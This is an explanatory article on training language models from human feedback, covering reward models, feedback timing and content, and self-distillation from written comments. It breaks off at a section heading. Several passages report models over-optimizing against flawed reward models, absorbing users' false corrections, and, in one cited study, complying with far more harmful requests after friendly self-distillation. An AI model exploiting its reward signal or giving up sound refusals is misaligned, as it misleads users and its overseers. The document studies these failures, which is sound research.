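# Timing and content of human feedback in training AI models

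## How human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its output. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well an attempt went. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a comparable formula for scoring helpful answers or fair summaries, but people can usually recognize them, so RLHF derives the reward from people's judgments.

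*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces training on human feedback to systems such as TAMER (2009), which learned from a person's scores for an agent's actions, and traces its modern form to work from 2011 that used comparisons between behaviors instead of scores. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between short stretches of play, and in 2022 OpenAI made the method famous with InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. The method is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical result or runs a piece of code. Human feedback matters most for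 tasks where no such check exists.

### The training loop

Suppose a shop runs a language model that answers customers' questions. The shop gives refunds for 14 days after purchase. A customer asks about returning a kettle, and the model writes three sentences: keep the receipt, refunds are available for 30 days, and the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. Only the number of days is wrong. Training on human feedback would deal with such an answer roughly like this:

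1. The model samples outputs. For any prompt it can produce many different answers, and the rule that gives each possible answer a probability is the policy. For the refund question, the developers might draw one answer that says 30 days and another that says 14.
2. Raters judge the outputs. A rater can be a paid worker or an ordinary customer pressing a button. Most often the task is to choose the better of two answers.
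3. The developers fit a reward model to the judgments. This is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Fitting adjusts it until its numbers agree with the raters' choices as well as they can.
4. The policy produces fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

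Raters choose between two candidate answers, rather than write one themselves, because comparing is often much easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that good written answers are slow and expensive to collect, and that qualities such as politeness or tone have no single correct version to write down.

Developers use a reward model because people are slow to rate outputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that the reward model lets training reflect human preferences without the cost of asking a person about every output. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT's developers fitted the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then used its scores to train the policy on 31,000 prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the policy can keep learning from new outputs without waiting for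 people to rate them. Developers can later collect judgments on the improved policy's outputs, refit the reward model and repeat the process.

### From comparisons to scores

A rater's choice is not a number, so the developers need a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the reward of output $A$ given prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

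$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The formula allows for raters' mistakes and differing tastes by making the higher-scoring answer more likely, but not certain, to be chosen.

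To fit the reward model, the developers choose the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison with preferred output $y_w$ and rejected output $y_l$, they minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the 14-day answer 1.1 higher than the 30-day answer. If a rater also picks the 14-day answer, the loss is about 0.29 and the scores change only slightly. If the rater picks the 30-day answer, the loss is about 1.39 and training adjusts the gap three times as strongly. Surprising choices therefore change the reward model more, which helps when the rater is right and hurts when the rater is careless.

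The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the refund question would not change any of the probabilities. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) note in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the amount added can differ from one prompt to the next. So a score of 2 means nothing by itself, and comparisons alone cannot show that both answers to a question are bad. The basic formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality, so it treats any disagreement among them as noise.

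A single choice can also reflect several differences between answers. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on different language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. A reward model can't determine from this one comparison which of these properties led to the preference. That requires many comparisons in which the properties vary separately.

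### Training the policy against the scores

With a reward model in hand, the obvious thing to do is to make the policy score as high as possible. This tends to go wrong. The reward model is a rough copy of the raters' judgments, and a policy under enough pressure will find outputs that the reward model overrates. This is over-optimization: the score rises while real quality falls. The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point:

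$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference.

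Chi and colleagues give an exact solution to this objective, which multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the shop's model starts out giving the 30-day answer 80% of the time and the correct 14-day answer 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the 14-day answer 1.1 higher. The optimal policy gives the 14-day answer 43% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 69% with $\beta = 0.5$, and above 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. So if the penalty is heavy, the wrong answer can remain more common even when the reward model ranks the two correctly. A light penalty corrects the refund limit, but it would make the policy follow a mistake in the reward model just as closely.

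For a real language model nobody can list all the possible outputs, so developers approximate the solution. Three algorithms come up constantly:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes outputs more probable when they score better than a second network predicted, and limits how far the policy can move in one update.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network: it samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.
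- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves, with the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's standing in for the reward.

### One wrong answer, four kinds of feedback

Raters can do more than choose between two outputs. Kaufmann and colleagues count ratings, corrections, advice, natural language and implicit signals as feedback for RLHF. These forms differ in how much information they carry, as the example of the wrong refund limit shows.

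- A thumbs-down is a verdict, feedback that covers only whether or how far an output is good. It marks the whole answer as bad. The complaint could just as well be about the receipt, the card or an irritating tone, and nothing in it points to 14.
- A comparison is also a verdict, but a relative one. If two answers differ only in the number of days, choosing the 14-day answer isolates the error. A rater who sees 30 days beside 60 days may pick 30 as the smaller mistake, and the reward model will then learn to score "30 days" higher than "60 days" without any sign that both are wrong.
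- A correction supplies the right answer: the rater changes 30 to 14. Setting the new text against the old one also locates the error. What remains open is why the model went wrong, and whether 14 days holds for every product in the shop.
- An explanation gives the reason in words. The rater might write that the shop's policy page sets the limit at 14 days, and that the model should have read the number there instead of offering a figure common at other shops. Advice like that bears on questions about delivery and warranties too.

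This list is not a ranking. Any customer can give a thumbs-down in a second, while the explanation needs somebody who knows the policy page and has time to write. A wrong explanation can also mislead in more ways than a wrong click. The kinds of feedback also differ in how well they fit the training loop. The Bradley-Terry loss takes a prompt, a preferred output and a rejected output. A correction fits this format if the developers treat the rewritten answer as preferred to the original. The resulting comparison is unusually clean because the two texts differ only where the rater changed something. Developers can also state what they want before any output exists by writing a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring answers.

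### Four meanings of "when"

People use "when to give feedback" to mean at least four different quantities, which come from different fields. A result about one may not hold for the others.

Feedback can refer to one part of the output or to all of it. In the refund answer, the error is in the middle sentence, and a rater could mark that sentence or the whole reply. This is a position in the text, but it is easy to confuse with clock time because a model writes its words in order and an agent that uses software takes its actions in order. The distinction comes from reinforcement learning, where working out which action deserves the credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment. A game can reward an agent at every move, but Lambert explains that RLHF for language models usually gives one reward to the complete response, so the wrong sentence also lowers the score for the correct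 sentences about the receipt and the card.

Feedback also varies in how long after the output the rater judges it. The customer with the kettle may press thumbs-up straight away because the answer is clear and friendly. On day 20 the customer goes to the shop, the clerk refuses the refund, and the customer would now press thumbs-down. The first judgment is immediate feedback, and the second is hindsight feedback, given after the rater has seen what followed. Much of the vocabulary comes from education researchers, who have compared immediate with delayed feedback for decades. Their delays usually change when the student hears the answer, whereas the delay in the kettle example changes what the rater knows.

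The time a rater has also affects the feedback. Ten seconds are enough to notice that a reply is rude, but finding the policy page and reading the refund limit takes longer, and a rater without that time may reward the confident tone of the 30-day answer. This concern belongs to psychology and human-computer interaction. Kaufmann and colleagues place RLHF at the intersection of human-computer interaction and AI, and treat the difficulties of human labeling as a research subject of its own.

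Finally, developers may train on a judgment some time after a rater makes it. If a rater marks the 30-day answer in March and the developers run their training in June, the policy may by then have stopped giving that answer and started making some other error. This distinction also comes from reinforcement learning, where on-policy feedback concerns outputs of the current policy and off-policy feedback concerns outputs of an earlier version or of another model. Chi and colleagues make a related distinction between offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, and online RLHF, which keeps collecting comparisons from the policy as it changes.

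Small mismatches of this last kind are normal. Lambert notes that algorithms such as PPO are derived as on-policy methods, but most developers run them slightly off-policy by making several updates from one batch of outputs. To compensate, the algorithms weight each output, or each word in it, by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. If the 30-day answer had a probability of 0.8 when the model produced it and has 0.2 now, its weight is 0.25. This weighting corrects the statistics for outputs the developers already have, but they still need raters to judge any new mistakes.

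All four can vary independently. For example, the customer on day 20 might spend five seconds on the button and complain about the middle sentence, and the developers might use the complaint that same night.

### What research on human learners found

Researchers studied the content and timing of feedback to students long before anyone trained a language model. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) reviewed more than 100 publications and adopted Kulhavy and Stock's 1989 distinction between verification and elaboration. Verification is the judgment that an answer is right or wrong, and corresponds to a verdict. Elaboration is everything that helps the learner toward the right answer, including corrections and explanations.

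The 2015 meta-analysis *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes*, by Van der Kleij and colleagues, has the clearest numbers on the content of feedback. It drew 70 effect sizes from 40 studies. Feedback with an explanation had an average effect on test results of 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for the correct answer alone and 0.05 for a bare right-or-wrong mark. Explanations had their greatest advantage in learning that went beyond recall.

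Individual effects in that analysis varied widely, though, from −0.78 to 2.29, and Shute reports that about a third of the studies in two earlier meta-analyses found that feedback made learning worse. Longer feedback can also be less effective. In a 1985 experiment by Kulhavy and colleagues, undergraduates read a 2,400-word passage and answered 16 questions about it. Those who received only the correct answers learned more, and more efficiently, than those who also received an explanation of each error and a pointer to the relevant text.

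The evidence on timing is less consistent. In Kulik and Kulik's 1988 review of 53 studies, classroom studies usually favored immediate feedback, while experiments on learning the content of a test usually favored delay. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, cite a count of 39 studies of long-term retention: 16 favored delayed feedback, 12 favored immediate, and 11 found no significant difference. Shute found no consistent overall effect, and suggested that immediate feedback may help with procedural skills and difficult tasks, while delay may help students apply a concept to new problems. Van der Kleij and colleagues found that delayed feedback had smaller effects. In their data, the best timing seemed to depend on the kind of learning, but the interaction was not statistically significant.

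Studies of feedback timing may disagree partly because they use "delayed" to mean different things. *Mind the reading mind* (Swart, 2021) combined 104 comparisons covering 6,124 participants and found that feedback helped more directly after reading a text than during it. This result has little bearing on delays of a week. For delays of a few days in ordinary teaching, the best evidence is probably *ManyClasses 1*, a randomized experiment in 38 college classes. It estimated the difference between immediate and delayed feedback at 0.002, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The large differences found in some laboratory studies did not appear as a general effect across these courses.

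### Why the results need not hold for a model

The 0.49 for explanations and the classroom preference for quick feedback may not apply to training AI. Researchers explain these effects by human memory and motivation, and these reviews did not test neural networks.

One theory of why delayed feedback might help students is that a wrong answer is still fresh in mind right after they give it and interferes with learning the right one, but fades after a delay. Another is that delayed feedback works as a second, spaced study session, and people remember spaced material better. Smith and Kimball tested these theories on undergraduates learning trivia. Delay made students more likely to keep answers they had originally got right but did little for their errors, which supports the spacing theory. Shute's review adds other influences, including frustration, attention and mental overload.

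A model updated by gradient descent has no equivalent of that waiting period. The developers store the prompt, the output and the judgment. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces it. If the record sits on a disk for a month and the parameters don't change, the update is the same as it would have been on the first day. A delay matters when something else changes during it, as when the rater learns that the clerk refused the refund or other training alters the policy.

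Timing could still affect a network in ways that resemble human learning. The order of training examples affects the result because later updates can undo earlier ones, and something like a spacing effect might also occur. Evidence for that would have to come from experiments on models, not from the classroom studies, whose results conflict in any case.

A different problem with the results on content is that a bare mark did almost nothing for students, while comparisons, which also give only a verdict, were central to training InstructGPT. But a student in these studies gets one mark on one attempt at a question, whereas a policy can produce many answers to the same prompt and receive a score for each. Even a crude signal then gradually separates the better answers from the worse.

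In the standard training loop, a rater's written explanation never reaches the model, because the loss function takes a prompt and two outputs but no explanation. A student who reads that the refund limit is on the policy page can look there next time. If developers want the same explanation to change the model, they first have to turn it into something the algorithm can use, such as a rewritten answer or a score attached to particular words.

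## Training on written corrections and explanations

A language model can use a written comment as soon as the comment is in its prompt. If a rater tells the shop's model that the policy page sets the refund limit at 14 days, its next reply in that conversation will probably give the right number. But the comment doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model may tell the next customer 30 days again. Training on written feedback is meant to make the model answer new customers as it would if the comment were in its prompt.

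Many experiments on training with written feedback used only error messages from programs or critiques from larger AI models, which are cheaper than human comments and available in any quantity. An error message is also reliably about the model's output, while a customer's next message may not be. Success with these sources therefore doesn't guarantee success with human comments.

### Rewriting an output and imitating the rewrite

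The simplest approach is to let the model rewrite its output with the comment in view, then train it to produce the rewrite without the comment. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts:

1. InstructGPT summarized a post, and the researchers wrote a comment on the summary.
2. The model read the post, its summary and the comment, and wrote 20 new summaries.
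3. Another model turned the comment and each new summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers kept the summary closest to the comment, because comments often describe what a better text would contain.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the kept summaries from the posts alone.

Fine-tuning here minimizes $-\log \pi(y' \mid x)$, where $y'$ is the rewrite and $x$ is the original prompt. This loss is a sum over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model generates one at a time.

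After training on only 100 human comments, the model wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the original, uncorrected summaries. The test used 100 posts and both figures have standard errors of 5 points, so the gap is uncertain. The comments did affect the rewrites, however. Of the chosen rewrites, 72% used something from the comment, compared with 15% of rewrites made without it. Larger models were much better at following corrections at the time. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the smallest in 1%.

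Imitation gives every token of the rewrite equal weight. If the shop's model corrects 30 to 14 and also adds a cheerful greeting, fine-tuning teaches both. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) documents this problem in image generators. When an image missed a requirement, an AI critic rewrote its prompt, and a student model learned from the full rewrites. The student started replacing plain backgrounds with the kind of scenery the critic tended to add, but its images followed users' requests barely better than before.

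### Self-distillation

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher model. In self-distillation both are the same model, but only the teacher has the feedback in its prompt. The teacher doesn't have to write anything. It goes through the student's original answer and computes how probable each token would have been, given the feedback. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$, with prompt $x$ and feedback $f$, the training signal is

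$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the shop's model has written "refunds are available for" and gives the token "30" a probability of 0.40. With the rater's comment in the prompt, the probability drops to 0.02. The signal is $\log 0.02 - \log 0.40 \approx -3.0$, so training makes "30" less probable at this point. The word "receipt" in the sentence before might have a probability of 0.70 either way, which gives a signal of zero and leaves it alone. The calculation also works for tokens that the student didn't write. If the comment raises "14" from 0.10 to 0.90, its signal is about +2.2, and training can promote the right number even though the answer never contained it.

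GRPO, by contrast, assigns one number to the whole answer. Self-distillation gets its credit assignment from the model's own reading of the comment.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, built this into an algorithm called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). For programming problems it works as follows:

1. The model samples several solutions to a problem.
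2. A program runs them and returns text such as "division by zero" with a line number.
3. The same model receives the problem again together with this message and, if another attempt in the group succeeded, that solution. It then computes the probability of each token in the failed attempt.
4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

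The algorithm holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each step. Otherwise the teacher could come to match the student by learning to ignore the feedback. The teacher also has to change slowly between steps, because training eventually broke down when it copied every update of the student.

On 131 contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Part of the advantage came from the content of the messages and part from locating the errors. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token signals into one number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. Fine-tuning the model on the teacher's successful answers, a version of revise-and-imitate, reached 42.7% and lowered scores on tests unrelated to programming more than SDPO did.

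In a second set of experiments, on science questions and the use of software tools, the only feedback was the model's own successful attempts at the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better on biology. No person wrote feedback in either set of experiments. The method depends on the teacher model's ability to use the feedback. The gains shrank on smaller models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on one with 1.5 billion parameters.

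#### What the teacher should see

Giving the teacher more information does not always improve results. In the programming experiments, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to repeat it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that raw error messages show that an attempt failed but often not which decision caused the failure. Having the model first work out the cause recovered much of the performance lost with raw messages.

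*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews a comparison in mathematics between a teacher given the reference solution and one given a critique. An AI model wrote the critique, copying the student's correct steps word for word and rewriting only the wrong ones. Using the critique beat using the reference solution by 5.27 percentage points and GRPO by 16.11. The reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities almost everywhere, even in steps that were already right, while the critique changed them mainly at the errors. A rater's correction that leaves the good parts alone has the same property, although this experiment didn't test human corrections.

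A teacher model that is given the answer can also train out useful hesitation. It assigns lower probability to words like "wait" or "maybe", and the student learns to explore fewer approaches. In one experiment in the review, self-distillation raised accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The evidence on forgetting is mixed. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO kept earlier abilities slightly better than GRPO after training on one task, whereas Robert and Qader cite work in which SDPO specialized quickly and then collapsed when the tasks kept changing. Training on comments month after month is closer to the case of changing tasks.

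### Combining critiques with rewards

SDPO needs no reward, but one is often available alongside the text. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both. The student was Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques instead of a person.

1. The student attempts a problem, and a program or an AI judge scores the attempt.
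2. The larger model writes a critique.
3. The student reads the critique and tries again.
4. Training makes the second attempt more or less probable as a response to the original problem, without the critique. How strongly depends on its score minus the average score of the first attempts.

The choice of average in step 4 can determine whether the student learns from its revisions. Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, and after the critiques all four second attempts are. Each revision gets +0.75 when measured against the first-attempt average of 0.25, so the student learns from it. Ordinary GRPO would use the average of the second attempts instead. Each revision would then get zero, and the student would learn nothing even though it still fails three times in four without help.

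Song and colleagues also tested a second method, which trains the student to predict the critique $c$ from the problem $x$ and its own attempt $y$. This adds a loss of $-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$. The idea is that a model that can predict the critique has learned something about what makes an answer wrong. The scores below are for first attempts, with no critique at test time.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
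|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| LitBench (stories, scored from 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The large gains are on puzzles that resemble the training problems, and the mathematics gains are modest. An AI model judged the stories, so part of that improvement may be a closer match to the kind of story that model rates highly.

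In a further test, ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange, with critiques in the prompt but no special training objective, left first attempts at the logic puzzles at 0.35. The student learned to use critiques when it got them but did no better without them. In another test, replacing each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct made training on revisions less effective, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the second try.

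### Learning which outputs draw which comments

A developer can also train a model on written comments without rewriting its outputs or scoring them. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a feedback-conditional policy, a model that takes a comment in its prompt and produces the kind of output that would receive that comment.

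1. The model answers a set of questions, and a commenter describes each answer in words.
2. Fine-tuning puts the comment in front of the question and trains the model to reproduce the answer. Good and bad answers both stay in the data, since the comment tells them apart.
3. The model then answers new questions with a favorable comment in the prompt. The commenter describes what it actually wrote, and the next round of training pairs the answer with this fresh comment.
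4. In use, the prompt again contains a favorable comment.

If the first training stage works perfectly, the result follows Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by the chance that the answer would receive comment $c$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The shop's model gives the 30-day answer 80% of the time and the 14-day answer 20%. Suppose raters write "matches the policy page" on about 90% of 14-day answers and, by mistake, on about 5% of 30-day answers. The products are 0.18 for the 14-day answer and 0.04 for the 30-day answer, so with that comment in its prompt the model gives the 14-day answer 82% of the time. Occasional mistakes by raters weaken the effect but don't reverse it.

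The model learns to distinguish favorable comments from critical ones. On MATH500 it got 68.5% right with a favorable comment in its prompt and 17.1% with a harshly critical one. Across five mathematics benchmarks, fine-tuning on the comments raised accuracy from 27.0% to 28.8%, and the later rounds raised it to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. GPT-5-nano, a small AI model, wrote the comments. When it imitated the looser style of ordinary users instead of professional reviewers, accuracy was 2.5 points lower, which suggests that polished comments aren't essential. However, real users also misunderstand answers and change the subject, and the imitation tested little of that.

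The method also relies on scores more than the paper's title implies. Luo and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect answer per problem for the first stage, and used numerical scores to select the favorable comments. Separately, comments about length made the answers shrink over many rounds, because asking for answers that would be praised as concise produced shorter answers, which drew more such praise. Removing those comments fixed the problem.

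### Comments and edits from paid annotators

The largest of these experiments with human comments is Wang, Zeng and colleagues' *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset that NVIDIA built with more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five annotators commented on each response. They each wrote 50 to 250 words, starting with how helpful the response was. A separate group then edited responses based on the comments. The dataset has comments on about 82,000 responses and edits of about 14,000.

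Separating the two jobs revealed that, early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they personally disliked, often by deleting text, which is quicker than writing it. Wang and colleagues sent these tasks back for a second edit and kept the bad versions as negative examples. They also left out responses that most annotators had found perfect or useless, because perfect responses needed no edit and useless ones needed a complete rewrite.

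Two new models were trained on the comments and edits, one to comment and one to edit. When a user asks a question, an ordinary model drafts an answer, the feedback model writes ten comments, and the edit model revises the draft using up to three that contain criticism. This happens while the user waits and doesn't change the drafting model's parameters. At first the edit model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, because human edits preserve most of the original text and copying it was an easy way to lower the training loss. Reinforcement learning stopped this by using a reward model that scored good edits above bad or missing ones.

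On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests scored by an AI judge, the system raised one Llama-based model's score from 62.4 to 74.8 and a stronger one's from 85.0 to 87.0, though the stronger model's confidence intervals overlapped. Generating more drafts and comments and picking the best result brought the stronger model to 92.7. People compared 44 answers from this larger system with the unaided model's. They preferred the larger system's answer 16 times and the unaided model's 7 times, and saw little difference in the other 21.

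Comments mattered most for hard requests. On Arena Hard, an edit model trained without comments scored 84.5, while a comparable model with comments scored 86.4 and the unedited drafts scored 85.0. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the model without comments scored higher than the model with them, 67.4 to 64.4.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the system's finished answers, so the human comments affected the models' weights indirectly. The stronger drafting model rose from 85.0 to 88.4 on Arena Hard without needing the feedback and edit models at run time. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but it was learning from drafts by the stronger model, so the comments and edits don't account for the whole gain.

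### Learning from what users write next

Annotators are expensive, and users already write corrections unprompted. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a model whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

To learn from this, Kleine Buening and colleagues apply SDPO with the user's reply as the feedback. The teacher's prompt contains the original question and the complaint, labeled as a future message that should guide the answer. With the complaint in the prompt, "YES" is still a likely first word, but the words after it become much less probable. Training lowers the probability of those words and keeps the "YES". Nobody has to classify the complaint, write a corrected answer or fit a reward model.

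They trained on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. For Qwen3-8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the share of prompts on which it followed precise formatting instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Scores for creative writing, mathematics, coding and general knowledge also improved somewhat. These gains are small, but they came from human text that is normally thrown away and that was written in reply to older models' answers. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

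*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. It classed 26.5% as renewed attempts that contained feedback and only 1.25% as praise. For each renewed attempt, Llama 3.1 8B used the feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory answer. The rewrite and the original then formed a preference pair for DPO, which trains the model towards the rewrite and away from the original.

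Participants in a ten-person study preferred the trained model to the original Llama model in 72.6% of comparisons. An AI judge also rated it above a model trained on answers that Llama had regenerated without the feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, Jin and colleagues replaced them with answers from Llama but kept the users' messages. The data may therefore pair a complaint about a ChatGPT mistake with a Llama answer that doesn't contain that mistake.

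In their mathematics experiment, simulated users pointed out steps that human annotators had marked as faulty, with comments like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but didn't give the right answer. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, so comments that only located the error were enough to help.

### Bad comments, changes of subject and silence

Self-distillation measures how a comment changes the model's answer, without checking whether the comment is right. If a customer wrongly insists that the refund limit is 60 days and the model accepts the claim, the teacher will give "60" a higher probability, and the trained model will repeat the error to other customers. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell a well-meaning user from one trying to steer the model toward unsafe behavior. They suggest adding principles for interpreting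 feedback to the teacher's prompt, but did not test this.

Sincere praise and anger can also mislead a model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users tended to praise a model when it went along with improper requests, and some did so to get it to comply further. *WildReward* (2026) reports that users often responded negatively when the model had correctly refused. Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses that Liu, Zhang and Choi sampled, so feedback on them adds little noise overall. But that noise mostly affects what the model learns about safety, where a few bad examples can do disproportionate harm.

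Removing hostile users would not be enough to keep a model safe, because training on friendly comments can also weaken its refusals. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3 14B on 20 harmful requests that it initially refused or answered safely. An AI model played a friendly user who accepted and praised the refusals. After repeated rounds of self-distillation, the model complied with up to 64% of the harmful requests in a separate test, compared with 31% at the start. Even the fixed comment "I like owls" increased compliance, so the content of the comments can't be the whole explanation. In preliminary tests, randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, but some specially selected ones did. A developer who trains on friendly comments would still need to test refusals after each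 round. The benchmarks that Kleine Buening and colleagues used to show gains from WildChat don't measure refusals.

Many follow-up messages aren't about the quality of the previous response. Jin and colleagues classified 40.4% of user messages as new requests. Self-distillation works fairly well even when the subject changes abruptly. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4, the arithmetic question hardly changed the probabilities the model assigned to the email, so the training signal was close to zero. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a random sample of WildChat instead of the 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback, it still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

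Messages that add a new wish to the original request are harder to interpret. Someone who asks for a chart and then for a label on its axis may be correcting an omission or may have just thought of the label. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a strong model rewrite answers according to such messages, then compared the rewrites with fresh answers by the same model. A reward model scored the rewrite higher 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the follow-up. Many rewrites evidently served the second message at the expense of the first. Training on the rewrites improved results on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

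Jin and colleagues got better results, but they filtered their data heavily. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Training on the filtered data raised the score on a test based on real users' requests by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points without the filter. Most of the benefit therefore depended on using a reward model to select which users' feedback to train on, and a reward model that shares the users' mistakes would not filter them out.

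Most users say nothing about an answer's quality. For requests without a follow-up, Jin and colleagues summarized each user's preferences from earlier conversations, sampled 64 answers, and had a reward model pick the best and worst for that user. They then used these pairs for DPO. Compared with using a reward model that ignored the user, this raised the win rate for fitting personal preferences from 52.7% to 61.0%, but hardly changed the result on AlpacaEval, 77.9% against 77.0%. The method needs earlier conversations to summarize, so it can't learn from a first-time customer who reads the wrong refund limit and leaves. The researchers kept only users with enough past conversations and meaningful feedback. Within that group, data from 1,268 users trained a better model than the same amount from 10 talkative ones.

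## When an explanation is worth more than a verdict

A rater can pick the better of two answers about a refund in about a minute. Explaining the choice might take six minutes, because the rater has to find the policy page, read the limit and write a sentence or two. Verdicts are also easier to combine, because developers can count ten raters' choices, while ten explanations may raise ten different points. But a verdict doesn't show which difference between the answers led to the choice. A correct explanation narrows that down, though the rater may have misread the page or made up the reason after choosing.

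Raters who explain their judgments therefore have time to give fewer verdicts. Experimental results differ on whether the explanations are worth the lost verdicts, partly because the experiments use the explanations in different ways.

### What a reason adds to a choice

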